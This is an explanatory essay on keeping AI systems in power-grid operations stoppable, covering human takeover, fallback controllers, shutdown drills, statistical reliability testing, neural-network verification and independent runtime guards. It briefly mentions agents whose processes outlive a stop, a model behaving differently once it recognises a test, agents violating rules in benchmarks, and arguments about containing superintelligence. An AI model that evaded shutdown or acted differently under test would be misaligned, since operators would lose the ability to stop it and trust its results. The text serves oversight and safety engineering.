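The person also needs the authority to act. Carlucci and colleagues examined AI companies' published safety frameworks and found someone with the power to expand a model's deployment, but no named person with the power to restrict or pause it. A utility could easily make the same mistake by installing a disconnect switch without making clear whether the night shift may use it. If the night shift has to phone a manager first, the call uses up part of the time budget.

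### Designs that help people take over

Occasionally giving the work back to people improves their monitoring. In another experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) returned an automated engine-monitoring task to participants for ten minutes mid-session. Once the automation was back on, these participants detected significantly more of its failures than people who had never had the task back. The network operator could have staff control the voltage by hand for part of each week. However, the experiment covered only a few sessions, so it doesn't show how much practice preserves a skill for years.

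The order in which staff see the AI's work and its explanation may also matter. Carlucci and colleagues argue that reviewers who read an agent's explanation alongside its output tend to confirm the stated intention instead of judging the work independently, even when they are careful. They inferred this from public documents and didn't observe any reviewers, but the remedy takes little effort. The operator could show staff the plan and the network diagram first, and release the agent's explanation only after they have recorded their own view.

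Earlier warnings may be the easiest way to gain time. After the blackout, the European investigators recommended indicators that show when a grid has become weak, before anything trips. Similarly, the voltage controller could have an alarm that sounds after it takes two steps in the same direction that the voltage readings don't justify. The alarm would sometimes be false, and staff who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore them, so the operator would have to test it with those staff.

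### What takes over when the AI stops

Switching everything off does not make a distribution network safe, so when the AI stops, the hypothetical operator needs a fallback controller, people who can run the network manually, or both.

The obvious fallback for the voltage controller is the conventional regulator that many transformers already have, which moves the taps when the voltage drifts too far from a set point. It is simple and well understood, but the handover can still cause problems. If the AI has been holding the voltage 3% below nominal to save energy and the regulators are set to nominal, every transformer starts raising the voltage at about the same time when the AI stops, and demand rises with it. Engineers can prevent this jump by having the fallback continuously copy the live settings, so that it starts from them and moves back to nominal gradually.

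Manual operation depends on staffing as much as skill. Suppose a network has 24 transformers and each needs two minutes of attention every 15 minutes. That adds up to 48 minutes of work in each 15-minute period, which takes at least four people. A night shift of two could not keep up, however well trained they were. In Spain, transmission grid operators adjust voltage partly by hand, and Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal* lists changing transformer taps among the manual actions. This works only while changes are slow and there are enough people.

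A stop can also cause damage if it comes at the wrong moment. Carlucci and colleagues list several ways this can happen with a software agent. The stop may interrupt a job between its destructive and constructive halves, or leave files locked because the agent had exclusive use of them. Processes the agent started may keep running after it is stopped. Other automated systems may already have received its earlier output, and stopping the agent has no effect on them.

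If staff at the network operator suspended the agent's accounts while it was editing a switching plan, the server might keep the plan locked, and staff could not correct it while a crew waited in the field. If the agent had deleted the old version but not finished writing the new one, nobody would have a complete plan to follow. Engineers can deal with both problems without changing the AI model, by making the server release an account's locks when it suspends the account and keep the last complete version of every plan.

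Restarting the AI needs its own procedure, because the network will have changed while it was disconnected. A controller that resumes with old tap positions in memory could make a series of wrong moves. Before reconnecting the AI's outputs, the operator should establish why it stopped, load the current state and compare its proposed commands with the fallback's. Restarting is harder if the whole network has lost power. After the Iberian blackout, several attempts to restart parts of Spain from local power stations failed, and some regions had to wait for power from their neighbours, according to Power Magazine. Parts of Spain had no electricity for as long as 16 hours. Voice communications failed at distribution companies and generators. A fallback that depends on the public telephone network, or on an AI model in a distant datacentre, may be unavailable when staff need it.

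### When the plant can no longer do without the AI

An operator may gradually lose the ability to stop its AI, even if no one decides to give that ability up. Suppose the switching agent drafts 40 plans a day, and each would take a planner two hours by hand. Replacing the agent would take ten planners working eight-hour days. If the operator has kept only four, they can write 16 plans a day, and the backlog grows by 24 a day. That may be tolerable for a week of routine maintenance. After a storm, when repair crews can't start without plans, the backlog could keep thousands of homes without power, so managers would have a strong reason not to turn the agent off even though the off switch still works.

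Carlucci and colleagues include this danger in their list of eight hazards, describing it as a deployment that creates dependencies which prevent safe rollback or shutdown. They derive three constraints from it:

- The deployment must not create technical or operational dependencies that prevent rollback or an emergency shutdown at any point.
- If such a dependency appears, the company must detect it and restore the ability to shut down before the AI carries out any more safety-relevant actions.
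- If losses have already occurred, the company must stop the AI by another route, such as isolating it from the network or revoking its credentials, and must remove the dependency before deploying it again.

The researchers derived these requirements by inverting the hazard and haven't tested them. They also wrote them for software development, where a company can usually pause the work. The second constraint is difficult to apply to a running network. If the operator has come to depend on the agent, halting the agent until that dependence ends would cause the harm the constraint is meant to prevent. A more practical version would apply earlier. The operator could not give the agent more work, or let a planner leave without a replacement, until a drill had shown that the network could still run without the agent.

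An operator can use AI heavily and still be able to give it up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which is concerned with far larger catastrophes, points out that people who delegate decisions may still have the power to decide, replacements, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A utility could let software write every plan and remain in control if it kept enough planners who were practised at writing plans themselves. Those planners must be paid even when nothing goes wrong, so the utility should count them as part of the AI's cost when deciding whether to buy it.

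### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

An operator may lose its AI for reasons unrelated to its own plant. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. The order cited national security but gave no specific details. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), complying meant disabling both models for every customer. The company had done so within seven hours of receiving the order, according to *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Moon, 2026).

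Customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but not to the whole service. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* explains that open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error and requests from other software to the model stopped working. New sessions in Anthropic's own products used the customer's default model or the older Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had been available only to vetted cyber-defenders and research partners. Some customers had paid to upgrade for Fable 5. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* described Americans struggling to get refunds, while Europeans had more success because EU law gave them 14 days to cancel.

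This was a mild case because older models were still available and Fable 5 had been on general release for only three days, so few customers could have built an essential process on it. A utility that had relied on a model for two years would have had much more trouble coping without it.

The service failed in two ways that have different consequences for infrastructure. When requests return an error, the agent stops and staff know it has stopped. When new sessions switch to another model, the agent keeps working with all the old model's permissions, even though nobody may have tested the new model for writing switching plans. That switch is convenient for an office assistant, but in a control room it would be an unapproved change. The operator should therefore configure its software to stop when the approved model is unavailable, and test any substitute in advance.

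Contracts offer little protection. A law-firm article on Mondaq quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let the company suspend a service that the law prohibits and exclude liability for the customer's losses. The article advises businesses to limit AI in critical processes and to test plans for switching to another provider, conventional technology or manual work. It also warns that hosting a model in the customer's country doesn't prevent a shutdown if the supplier can still connect to the datacentre. A second supplier would have helped in June, but if both suppliers faced the same order or security flaw, only manual work or conventional software would help.

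### A drill for the invented operator

Emergency planners already rely on exercises. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) advise AI developers to write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. The investigators of the Iberian blackout recommend realistic restart tests and joint training at least every three years. Three years is too long for the network operator because the model behind its agent changes several times a year.

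The drill should measure each part of the time budget separately and then show that the network can run without the AI. The pass marks below are illustrative.

| Exercise | What engineers do | What they record | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway controller, on a simulator | Make the controller keep raising the voltage while the crew does its normal work | Times of the fault, alarm, decision, transfer and recovery | The slowest crew finishes within 150 seconds, against 180 to harm |
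| Lost link, on a test feeder | Cut communication between the control room and the controller | When the conventional regulator takes charge, and whether both try to move the taps | The regulator is in sole charge within 60 seconds |
| A day without the controller, on the live network | Disconnect it for 24 hours, including the evening peak | Voltages, including at temporary meters at the ends of lines, and staff hours | Voltages stay within limits with the normal shift |
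| Planted mistakes, in a copy of the plan queue | Add a few dangerous plans over several months | The share that staff catch, and the time they spend on each plan | Staff catch at least nine in ten |
| A week without the agent | Suspend both accounts on a Friday evening, partway through drafting a plan | Locked files, messages still going out, the backlog, and errors in plans written by hand | Every urgent plan is ready on time, and an independent reviewer finds no dangerous errors |
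| Return to service | Reconnect each system in stages | Differences between its proposals and the fallback's | Staff explain every difference before restoring full permissions |

Crews shouldn't know when an exercise will start. A crew that is waiting for an alarm has little left to detect, just as the drivers in the simulator knew from the prompt when to take over. But staff should agree in advance to surprise exercises, and a supervisor who knows the plan must be able to cancel one if a real emergency begins. The planted plans must be in a copy of the queue that has no connection to SCADA, so that a mistake the crew misses can't open a breaker.

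The live exercises carry some risk. The operator can reduce it by first disconnecting the controller on a mild day, on one feeder that serves no hospital, and moving to the whole network after several successes. It also has to decide in advance at what voltage it would stop the exercise. If engineers judge a planned disconnection in good weather too dangerous, the fallback isn't ready for an unplanned disconnection.

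An operator may be able to fix a failed exercise without removing the AI. If running for a day without the controller takes two extra people, the operator can keep two people on call. If crews take 200 seconds to stop a runaway, engineers can slow the controller further or make the transfer automatic. If staff catch only six in ten planted mistakes, the operator could stop the agent from submitting plans and return it to drafting paragraphs for human planners.

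The most important exercise is to run without the agent during a storm, but it is also the hardest to hold. The agent is most valuable in a storm, when repair crews need dozens of plans in an hour, so no responsible operator would switch it off then as a test. The operator can instead replay the records of an old storm on a simulator and have planners work through it by hand. That would test the planners' speed and judgement, but it wouldn't show whether phones would fail, roads would flood or half the shift would be unable to get to work.

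## How much testing a control claim needs

Suppose the network operator disconnects its voltage controller in ten drills and the switch works every time. This is weak evidence, because a switch that failed one time in four would still pass all ten drills about 6% of the time. To claim that a stop function rarely fails, engineers need to set a target failure rate and run enough trials to rule out a much higher one.

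### Targets for safety functions

The usual targets are the safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508. For a function needed at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard limits the probability of failure on demand. For a function that is needed more often or runs continuously, the standard limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The limits below come from Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, and from *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015). Ladkin and Littlewood also calculated how much failure-free testing is needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a function meets each limit.

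| Level | Failure on demand, below | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

A SIL applies to a whole safety function, including its sensors and switches. Software that carries out part of the function inherits the level. IEC 61508 recommends methods for developing that software but doesn't require anyone to demonstrate its failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases in which a company had demonstrated the rate to an assessor, though they thought companies should do this routinely.

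### Counting the trials

Let p be the probability that a stop function fails on one demand. If the trials are independent, the function gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers choose n to bring this down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p. A stop command that is allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands needs about 3,000 trials without a failure for 95% confidence. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, at most one such test campaign in twenty would finish without a failure. For 99% confidence, the command needs about 4,600 trials without a failure.

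One failure doesn't rule out the claim, but supporting it then takes more trials. The chance of seeing at most one failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls to 5% at about 4,700 trials when p is 1 in 1,000. The operator has to decide in advance which result it will accept. If it plans for 3,000 clean trials but continues to 4,700 after a failure, a switch with that failure rate has a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%.

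A zero-failure rule also rejects some good equipment. A switch that fails a tenth as often as the target allows still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. If the operator plans from the start for 4,700 trials with one failure allowed, the chance of rejecting that switch falls to about 8%.

The operator can test the electronics of a stop far more thoroughly than it can test the people who use it, because automated trials take much less time. A script could suspend and restore the switching agent's accounts once a minute and finish 3,000 trials in 50 hours. A drill in which a crew has to notice an alarm and decide what to do might be possible twice a week, and 3,000 of those would take 29 years. In 15 weeks the operator could run 30 drills, enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 10, the limit for SIL 1.

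The exercise with planted mistakes has the same weakness. If staff catch nine of ten flawed plans, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that staff miss fewer than 39% of such plans. To show at the same confidence that staff miss fewer than one in ten, the operator needs a test of 29 flawed plans with no misses, or 46 with one miss.

For a function that works continuously, testers count hours instead of trials. Showing that it fails dangerously no more than once in a million hours takes about 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years on one machine. A thousand simulators running in parallel would need 125 days.

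### Failure rates too low to test

Some industries need much lower failure rates. The best-known figure comes from civil aviation, which requires fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, pointed out that this isn't unreasonable, because over 30 years a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure from just one of its many critical systems.

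Nobody can run a system long enough to show that it fails on no more than one ten-hour flight in a billion. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated that, at that failure rate, testing 10,000 copies at once would take an expected 114 years to produce the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

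Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine what an observer believed beforehand with the test results. They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is then t₀ / (t₀ + t). A controller that has worked for a year would have a 1 in 2 chance of lasting another year and a 1 in 11 chance of lasting another ten.

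Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to get fixed early and the rare ones remain. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total test time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

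Computers have since become much faster. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that emulators now make very long test campaigns feasible. They also rejected the hard numerical limits that other writers had read into their earlier paper, because what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence. But once engineers can run that many trials, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test equipment is sound and correctly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

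### Starting from what engineers already know

Testers usually know something about a device before they test it. They may know that it is simple, or that the same team's earlier devices worked. Ladkin and Littlewood mention a 2013 method that makes deliberately conservative predictions by combining a record of failure-free operation with evidence that the software has no faults.

How many trials such evidence saves depends on how sure it makes the inspectors. Suppose they are 90% sure that the disconnect switch has no design fault. To be cautious, they assume that a fault would make it fail just over once in 1,000 demands, because a failure rate just above the limit is the hardest breach to detect. After n clean trials, the probability that the switch breaches the limit is 0.1x / (0.9 + 0.1x), where x = (1 − p)ⁿ and p is 0.001. That falls to 5% after about 750 trials, a quarter of the original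 number. If the inspectors are only 50% sure, they need about 2,900 trials, almost as many as without the evidence.

The method therefore requires a strong initial belief, which must be justified. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a team whose last n products all succeeded. If an assessor starts from ignorance, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2), so eight faultless switches in a row would justify 90% confidence in the ninth. They warn that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, so the first eight may not be good evidence about the ninth.

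For a simple switch, 90% confidence that it has no faults seems attainable. It is hard to see what would justify that much confidence that a trained neural network, let alone a general-purpose agent, has no fault anywhere in its input space. Prior evidence therefore helps most with the parts that were already easiest to test.

### Assumptions that AI strains

The formula treats each trial as a random draw from the demands the system will meet in service. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in the trials and the inputs in service must follow an identical distribution, not just a similar one. They describe a developer who assured assessors that its software didn't depend on GPS. The software stopped working soon after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. Years of operation without a jammer nearby would not have revealed the dependence.

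A stop function is especially hard to sample fairly, because people mostly use it when something has already gone wrong. An operator would learn little about disconnecting in a storm from 3,000 disconnections on calm afternoons. Even if the trials match real demands and one demand in 100 comes during a storm, only about 30 of the 3,000 trials will cover storms. If all 30 succeed, the failure rate in storms could still be almost 10%. Testers can run extra storm trials and weight the results, but they first have to know which rare conditions matter.

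The trials must also be independent. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, explains that trials of many protection functions are close enough to independent because the functions return to a fixed starting state after each demand. Trials of an operating system that runs for months are not, because its behaviour depends on everything that has happened since it started. The voltage controller can meet the condition if engineers divide its work into runs from known starting states. But a thousand simulators replaying the same week of weather provide closer to one week of evidence than to a thousand.

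An agent that keeps notes and reads old messages is more like the operating system. Testers can start a new session for each trial, but that doesn't reproduce the state of an agent that has spent three weeks clearing a backlog. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in service, in which case more trials of the same kind don't help.

The formula also assumes that the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault and could make the software worse by any amount. An operator that fixes the voltage controller after a failure therefore can't simply add the earlier clean hours to the later ones. The yearly retraining raises the same problem even if nothing fails. A 125-day simulator campaign would use up a third of the year before the next version arrives. The developer replaces the agent's model several times a year,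 so a campaign that long might finish after the tested model had been replaced. The test count for a separate disconnect switch would remain valid through these changes.

Finally, somebody has to recognise every failure. This is easy for the voltage controller if the test equipment measures voltage everywhere, but the agent's switching plans need an expert to check them. At half an hour each, 3,000 plans would take 1,500 hours. If the expert noticed only half of the dangerous plans, the operator would need 6,000 plans to support the same claim. If the expert always missed one kind of mistake, checking more plans would not reveal it.

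### What a simulator can add

Simulators make large numbers of tests practical, and they can run faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a day could pass even their extreme requirement in 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. The voltage controller acts only every ten seconds, so its tests could also run faster than real time. But Butler and Finelli warned that slow systems usually need more computing per input, and that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

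A simulated run without failures counts as evidence only if the real network would have behaved the same way. The real failure rate can be as high as the simulated rate plus the rate at which the simulator misses a real failure. Suppose one real demand in 1,000 involves something the simulator leaves out, such as a tap changer that sticks in cold weather, and the controller fails each time. The real failure rate would then be at least 1 in 1,000, even if a billion simulated trials produced no failures.

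Engineers can estimate the simulator's error by comparing it with the real network, but the formula also applies to that comparison. A year of comparison with no dangerous disagreement gives them 8,760 hours of evidence, enough to rule out dangerous disagreements more frequent than about one in 2,900 hours, or three a year. The 3 million simulated hours can't support a claim of one failure in a million hours unless the engineers have some other reason to trust the simulator.

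Utilities have some grounds for trusting simulations of the grid. The physics of electrical networks is well understood, and a hundred utilities using the same simulator could pool their comparisons of its results with real grid behavior. There is no equivalent physics for the people who email the agent, so tests with a simulated contractor provide much weaker evidence than tests with a simulated transformer.

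### How consistently agents behave

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed recent measurements of agents. The researchers used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 research and file-handling tasks, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. Each model attempted each task five times, with random sampling turned off where possible. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made one in five tool calls fail.

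One study scored how consistent a model's results on a task are as (2s − 1)², where s is its share of successes. The score measures repeatability, so over five runs a model gets 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. Scores were low for all models, which means that agents able to do a task often failed to do it again. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones.

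Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, although accuracy rose substantially. Most models handled failed tools well but varied widely in how they handled reworded instructions. This variation matters for the invented operator because its planners might write "isolate feeder 12" one day and "take feeder 12 out" the next. The newest models broke rules less often than older ones. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and the most common were incorrect charges and refunds.

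HFES cites research by Rabanser and colleagues as evidence that AI is unsafe to run fully autonomously. The research supports doubts about consistency, but it covers neither control rooms nor stop commands, and it is too small to establish a low failure rate. If a model broke no rules on any of the airline test's 26 usable tasks, its violation rate could still be as high as 11%. Counting all 130 runs would lower this to 2.3%, but the five runs of each task are not independent. Rabanser and colleagues also used a language model to judge violations, and they acknowledge that it may be unreliable.

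The airline test originally had 50 tasks, but only 26 were left after other researchers found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers in the marking key. If nearly half the tasks in a widely used test of refunds and bookings were faulty, a test of switching plans could easily have errors too, including in the answers treated as correct.

### Crash tests and benchmarks

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) that more or better tests of this kind would still not certify an AI system. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30, because physics relates the force to the car's mass and deceleration. One test therefore covers many crashes that nobody has staged. No such theory connects a neural network's answer to one question with its answer to another.

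They imagine a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the safety test contains the word "help", the toy can pass by refusing any sentence with that word. It could still explain how to build a bomb to a child who asks without using the word. Networks do learn such shortcuts. Some image models learned to label every sports picture as tennis. Carchidi cites research that finds no established theory of how deep learning models generalise to new cases.

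This is a good argument against treating a benchmark score as a safety certificate, but a weaker one against testing in general. A pollster doesn't need a causal theory of voting to estimate a result from a random sample. Conventional software also lacks the car's physics. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that engineers can't assume a program that handles one input correctly will do the same with a similar one. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 still recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, while recognising that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

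A random sample needs a defined population to draw from, and benchmark questions are not a random sample of anything an operator will face. The operator can define such a population for the voltage controller's readings, but not for the agent's email. It has years of records showing how the readings vary together, so it can write down an operating envelope, sample within it and return to the conventional regulators when the readings leave it.

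Stanovsky and colleagues would require human approval for high-risk uses of deep learning. This is sensible for the agent, but the operator would still need to plant enough mistakes to test whether the approving staff catch them.

The operator could run the voltage controller on the real network for 3,000 hours, or 125 days, within a stated range of temperature, demand and solar output, with the conventional regulators ready to take over. If no dangerous voltage occurred, the operator could claim fewer than one dangerous voltage event per 1,000 hours under those conditions. That rate still allows almost nine events a year and is a hundred times the limit for SIL 1, so the controller would be acceptable only if something else prevented those events from causing harm.

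## Mathematical proof and independent guards

After 3,000 clean hours, the voltage controller could still cause almost nine dangerous voltage events a year. An independent guard, a simpler and separately verified device or program that blocks or replaces unsafe AI actions, can reduce the harm. Suppose the guard fails to catch one in every 1,000 such events. If it doesn't tend to fail at the same moments as the controller, there could be 8.76 × 0.001 harmful events a year, or about one in 114 years. Engineers can also address the events at their source by proving that the controller never gives certain commands. A proof covers inputs that no test campaign would reach, but only for properties that someone can state mathematically.

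### Proving a property for every input

A test runs a neural network on one input at a time. Neural network verification tries to prove that the output stays in a safe set for every input in a given set, such as every combination of 40 voltage readings between 90% and 110% of nominal. A useful property for the invented operator's controller would be that it never commands "raise" when one reading is above the upper limit and none is below the lower limit. The verification program, called a verifier, either proves the property, finds an input that breaks it or runs out of time.

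Many of the networks that engineers verify consist largely of units that compute ReLU(z), the larger of z and 0. Two such units are enough to show the main difficulty:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x from −1 to 1

At least one of the two terms is always 0, so y is the absolute value of x, and its true range is [0, 1]. The quickest method, interval bounds, calculates the range of each term separately. Each term lies in [0, 1], so the method puts their sum in [0, 2]. That range is correct but too loose, because it allows both terms to be 1 at once, which no value of x can produce. If the safety limit for y were 1.5, interval bounds could not prove this network safe, although it is.

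Splitting the inputs at x = 0 solves the problem. For x from −1 to 0, the first term is 0 and the second lies in [0, 1]. For x from 0 to 1, the second term is 0 and the first lies in [0, 1]. Both halves give [0, 1], which is the true range.

In a larger network, each unit may need its own split, and each split can double the number of cases, so n units may produce 2ⁿ cases. Ten units would give 1,024 cases, and fifty would give about 10¹⁵, which would take about 36 years to check at a million cases a second.

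Good verifiers avoid most of the splits. One way is to bound each unit by a sloping line instead of a constant. For x from −1 to 1, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels the x and gives y ≤ 1 without a split. Many units in a real network also stay on, or stay off, for the whole set of inputs, so the verifier doesn't need to split them.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in all cases. The problem is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. One condition in the puzzle might be "a or b or not c", with 1 for true and 0 for false. ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. A network that adds up one such unit for each condition can reach a total of 0 only if the puzzle has a solution (extra units rule out in-between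 values such as 0.5). A verifier that was fast for every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

### What current verifiers can handle

The hardness result concerns the worst case, and verifiers do much better on many practical networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines sloping bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

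The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (the numbers set by training) to 138 million. The largest network's size is less impressive than it looks, because it classifies images and some of its problems let only a single pixel change. The number of units that can switch on or off within the set of inputs matters more than the number of parameters. The competition included problems from six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. In a separate run on those classifiers, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 problems in the 1,000 seconds allowed for each.

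The voltage controller is likely to be small enough for such tools. The competition's standard examples include a set of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU units. Verifying their properties originally took between seconds and days, and some attempts never finished. The 2026 rules allowed about two minutes for each. Even if proving the controller's properties took a few hours, the operator could do it again after every yearly retraining.

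A proof's reliability depends on the program that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. The winner did so once and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues name a long-term goal of requiring verifiers to write out each proof so that another program can check it.

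The organisers list no wrong answers for the runner-up, vibecheck. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which suggests that AI can make verification tools less work to build. The lack of listed wrong answers doesn't show that vibecheck is free of errors, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the competition's problems in advance.

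### From a safe output to a safe grid

Power engineers have started to apply these methods to their own networks. Grid operators regularly solve the AC optimal power flow problem to work out how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without breaching any limit. Exact solutions are slow to compute, so researchers train neural networks to predict them. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, calculated the worst breach that a neural network could cause for any demand within a stated range. They trained the network to reduce this figure and verified the finished network separately. They did this for test grids with 57 to 793 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect.

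The worst-case breaches were substantially smaller than those of networks trained without this step, and the predictions stayed about as accurate. The worst case is still a breach, though, and the proof only puts an upper limit on how far the settings could go wrong. An engineer has to decide whether the grid can tolerate an error of that size.

Giraud and colleagues also found that a network's design affects what can be proved about it. When a network predicts only generator settings, a conventional program must calculate the voltages and flows. That program repeats its calculation until the answer settles, a process that a verifier can't analyze. A network that predicts every voltage directly avoids this problem, because the other quantities can be calculated from the voltages with algebra. But this design follows the physics less closely, because its predictions may not balance supply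 and demand. The researchers accepted an imbalance of up to 1% across the system. On a grid carrying 40,000 MW, that is 400 MW, roughly the output of a medium-sized power station.

All these proofs cover a network's output at a single moment. Proving that a plant stays safe while a controller runs it for months also requires a model of the plant. One method uses a barrier function, a formula whose value is negative in every permitted starting state and positive in every unsafe one. If no single step of the controller and plant together can take the value from negative to positive, the plant never becomes unsafe. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for control engineers, explains how to check such conditions with the competition's winning tool.

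The systems are still small. The competition's control tasks describe the state of the plant with two to six numbers, while the invented operator's controller reads 40 voltages. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann accepts that it may not be tractable to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She favours training a second network to serve as the barrier function, because checking a candidate is much easier than finding one.

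Even a complete proof would cover only what its specification mentions, so it could still miss overvoltage at the unmetered end of a line.

### Does undecidability rule out control?

Some computer scientists argue that for sufficiently advanced AI, the obstacle is one of principle. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, imagine a checker that can tell, for any program and any input, whether running the program will harm people. Their proof that no such checker can exist goes as follows:

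1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that runs T on I and, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm exactly when T finishes, so the checker's verdict on it reveals whether T finishes.
4. The checker could therefore tell, for every program, whether it ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

Rice's theorem generalises the result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No method can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) draws on limits of this kind, among many other arguments, to conclude that people cannot fully control advanced AI.

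The usual reply is that these theorems rule out only a checker that is right about every program. An engineer needs only a program that can be checked, and can reject the rest. The voltage controller always finishes, because it does a fixed number of additions and multiplications. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that formal verification works for restricted programs, and give train scheduling as an example. But they argue that a superintelligence could not be restricted this way, because the problems people would want it to solve require general programs that take in the state of the whole world.

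This answer has some force against the switching agent, which might be able to write and run new programs. But it assumes that containment means stopping every harmful action and allowing every harmless one. A guard can drop the second requirement and block any plan it can't confirm as safe. In the extreme, a guard that blocked everything would be safe and trivial to verify.

The theorems therefore don't establish how much useful work a cautious guard would reject in practice. If it rejected four good switching plans out of 40 a day, and a planner needed two hours to write each one by hand, the extra work would take up one planner's full working day.

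### A guard that works whatever the AI does

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture. It has an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified controller, and a switch between them. The switch hands over to the simple controller while the plant is still in a state from which that controller can recover. Runtime assurance is the general name for checking a system's actions this way as it runs. A safety filter is a variant that alters each command only as much as safety requires.

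The idea has since entered AI standards and research plans. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers non-AI safety functions for AI-controlled equipment. They would allow AI to act without routine human involvement where people are too slow, as in balancing loads within milliseconds, but only within fixed limits and with a fallback. Ammann describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller whose combined behaviour is certified.

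A water tank shows why this can work. Suppose the tank overflows above 300 cm, the water rises by at most 2 cm a minute, and the inlet valve takes 5 minutes to close. An AI system decides when to fill the tank. The guard is a small device with one rule: when the water reaches 290 cm, close the valve and ignore the AI until the level has fallen.

While the valve is closing, the level rises by at most 5 × 2 = 10 cm, so it never goes above 300 cm. The AI appears nowhere in this argument. It could be faulty, badly trained or under an attacker's control, and the tank still would not overflow. What the argument does need is a set of facts about the equipment:

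- **The sensor is right and up to date.** If the guard reads the level once a minute, the water may rise 2 cm between readings. If the sensor can also read 1 cm too low, the guard must act at 300 − 2 × (5 + 1) − 1 = 287 cm.
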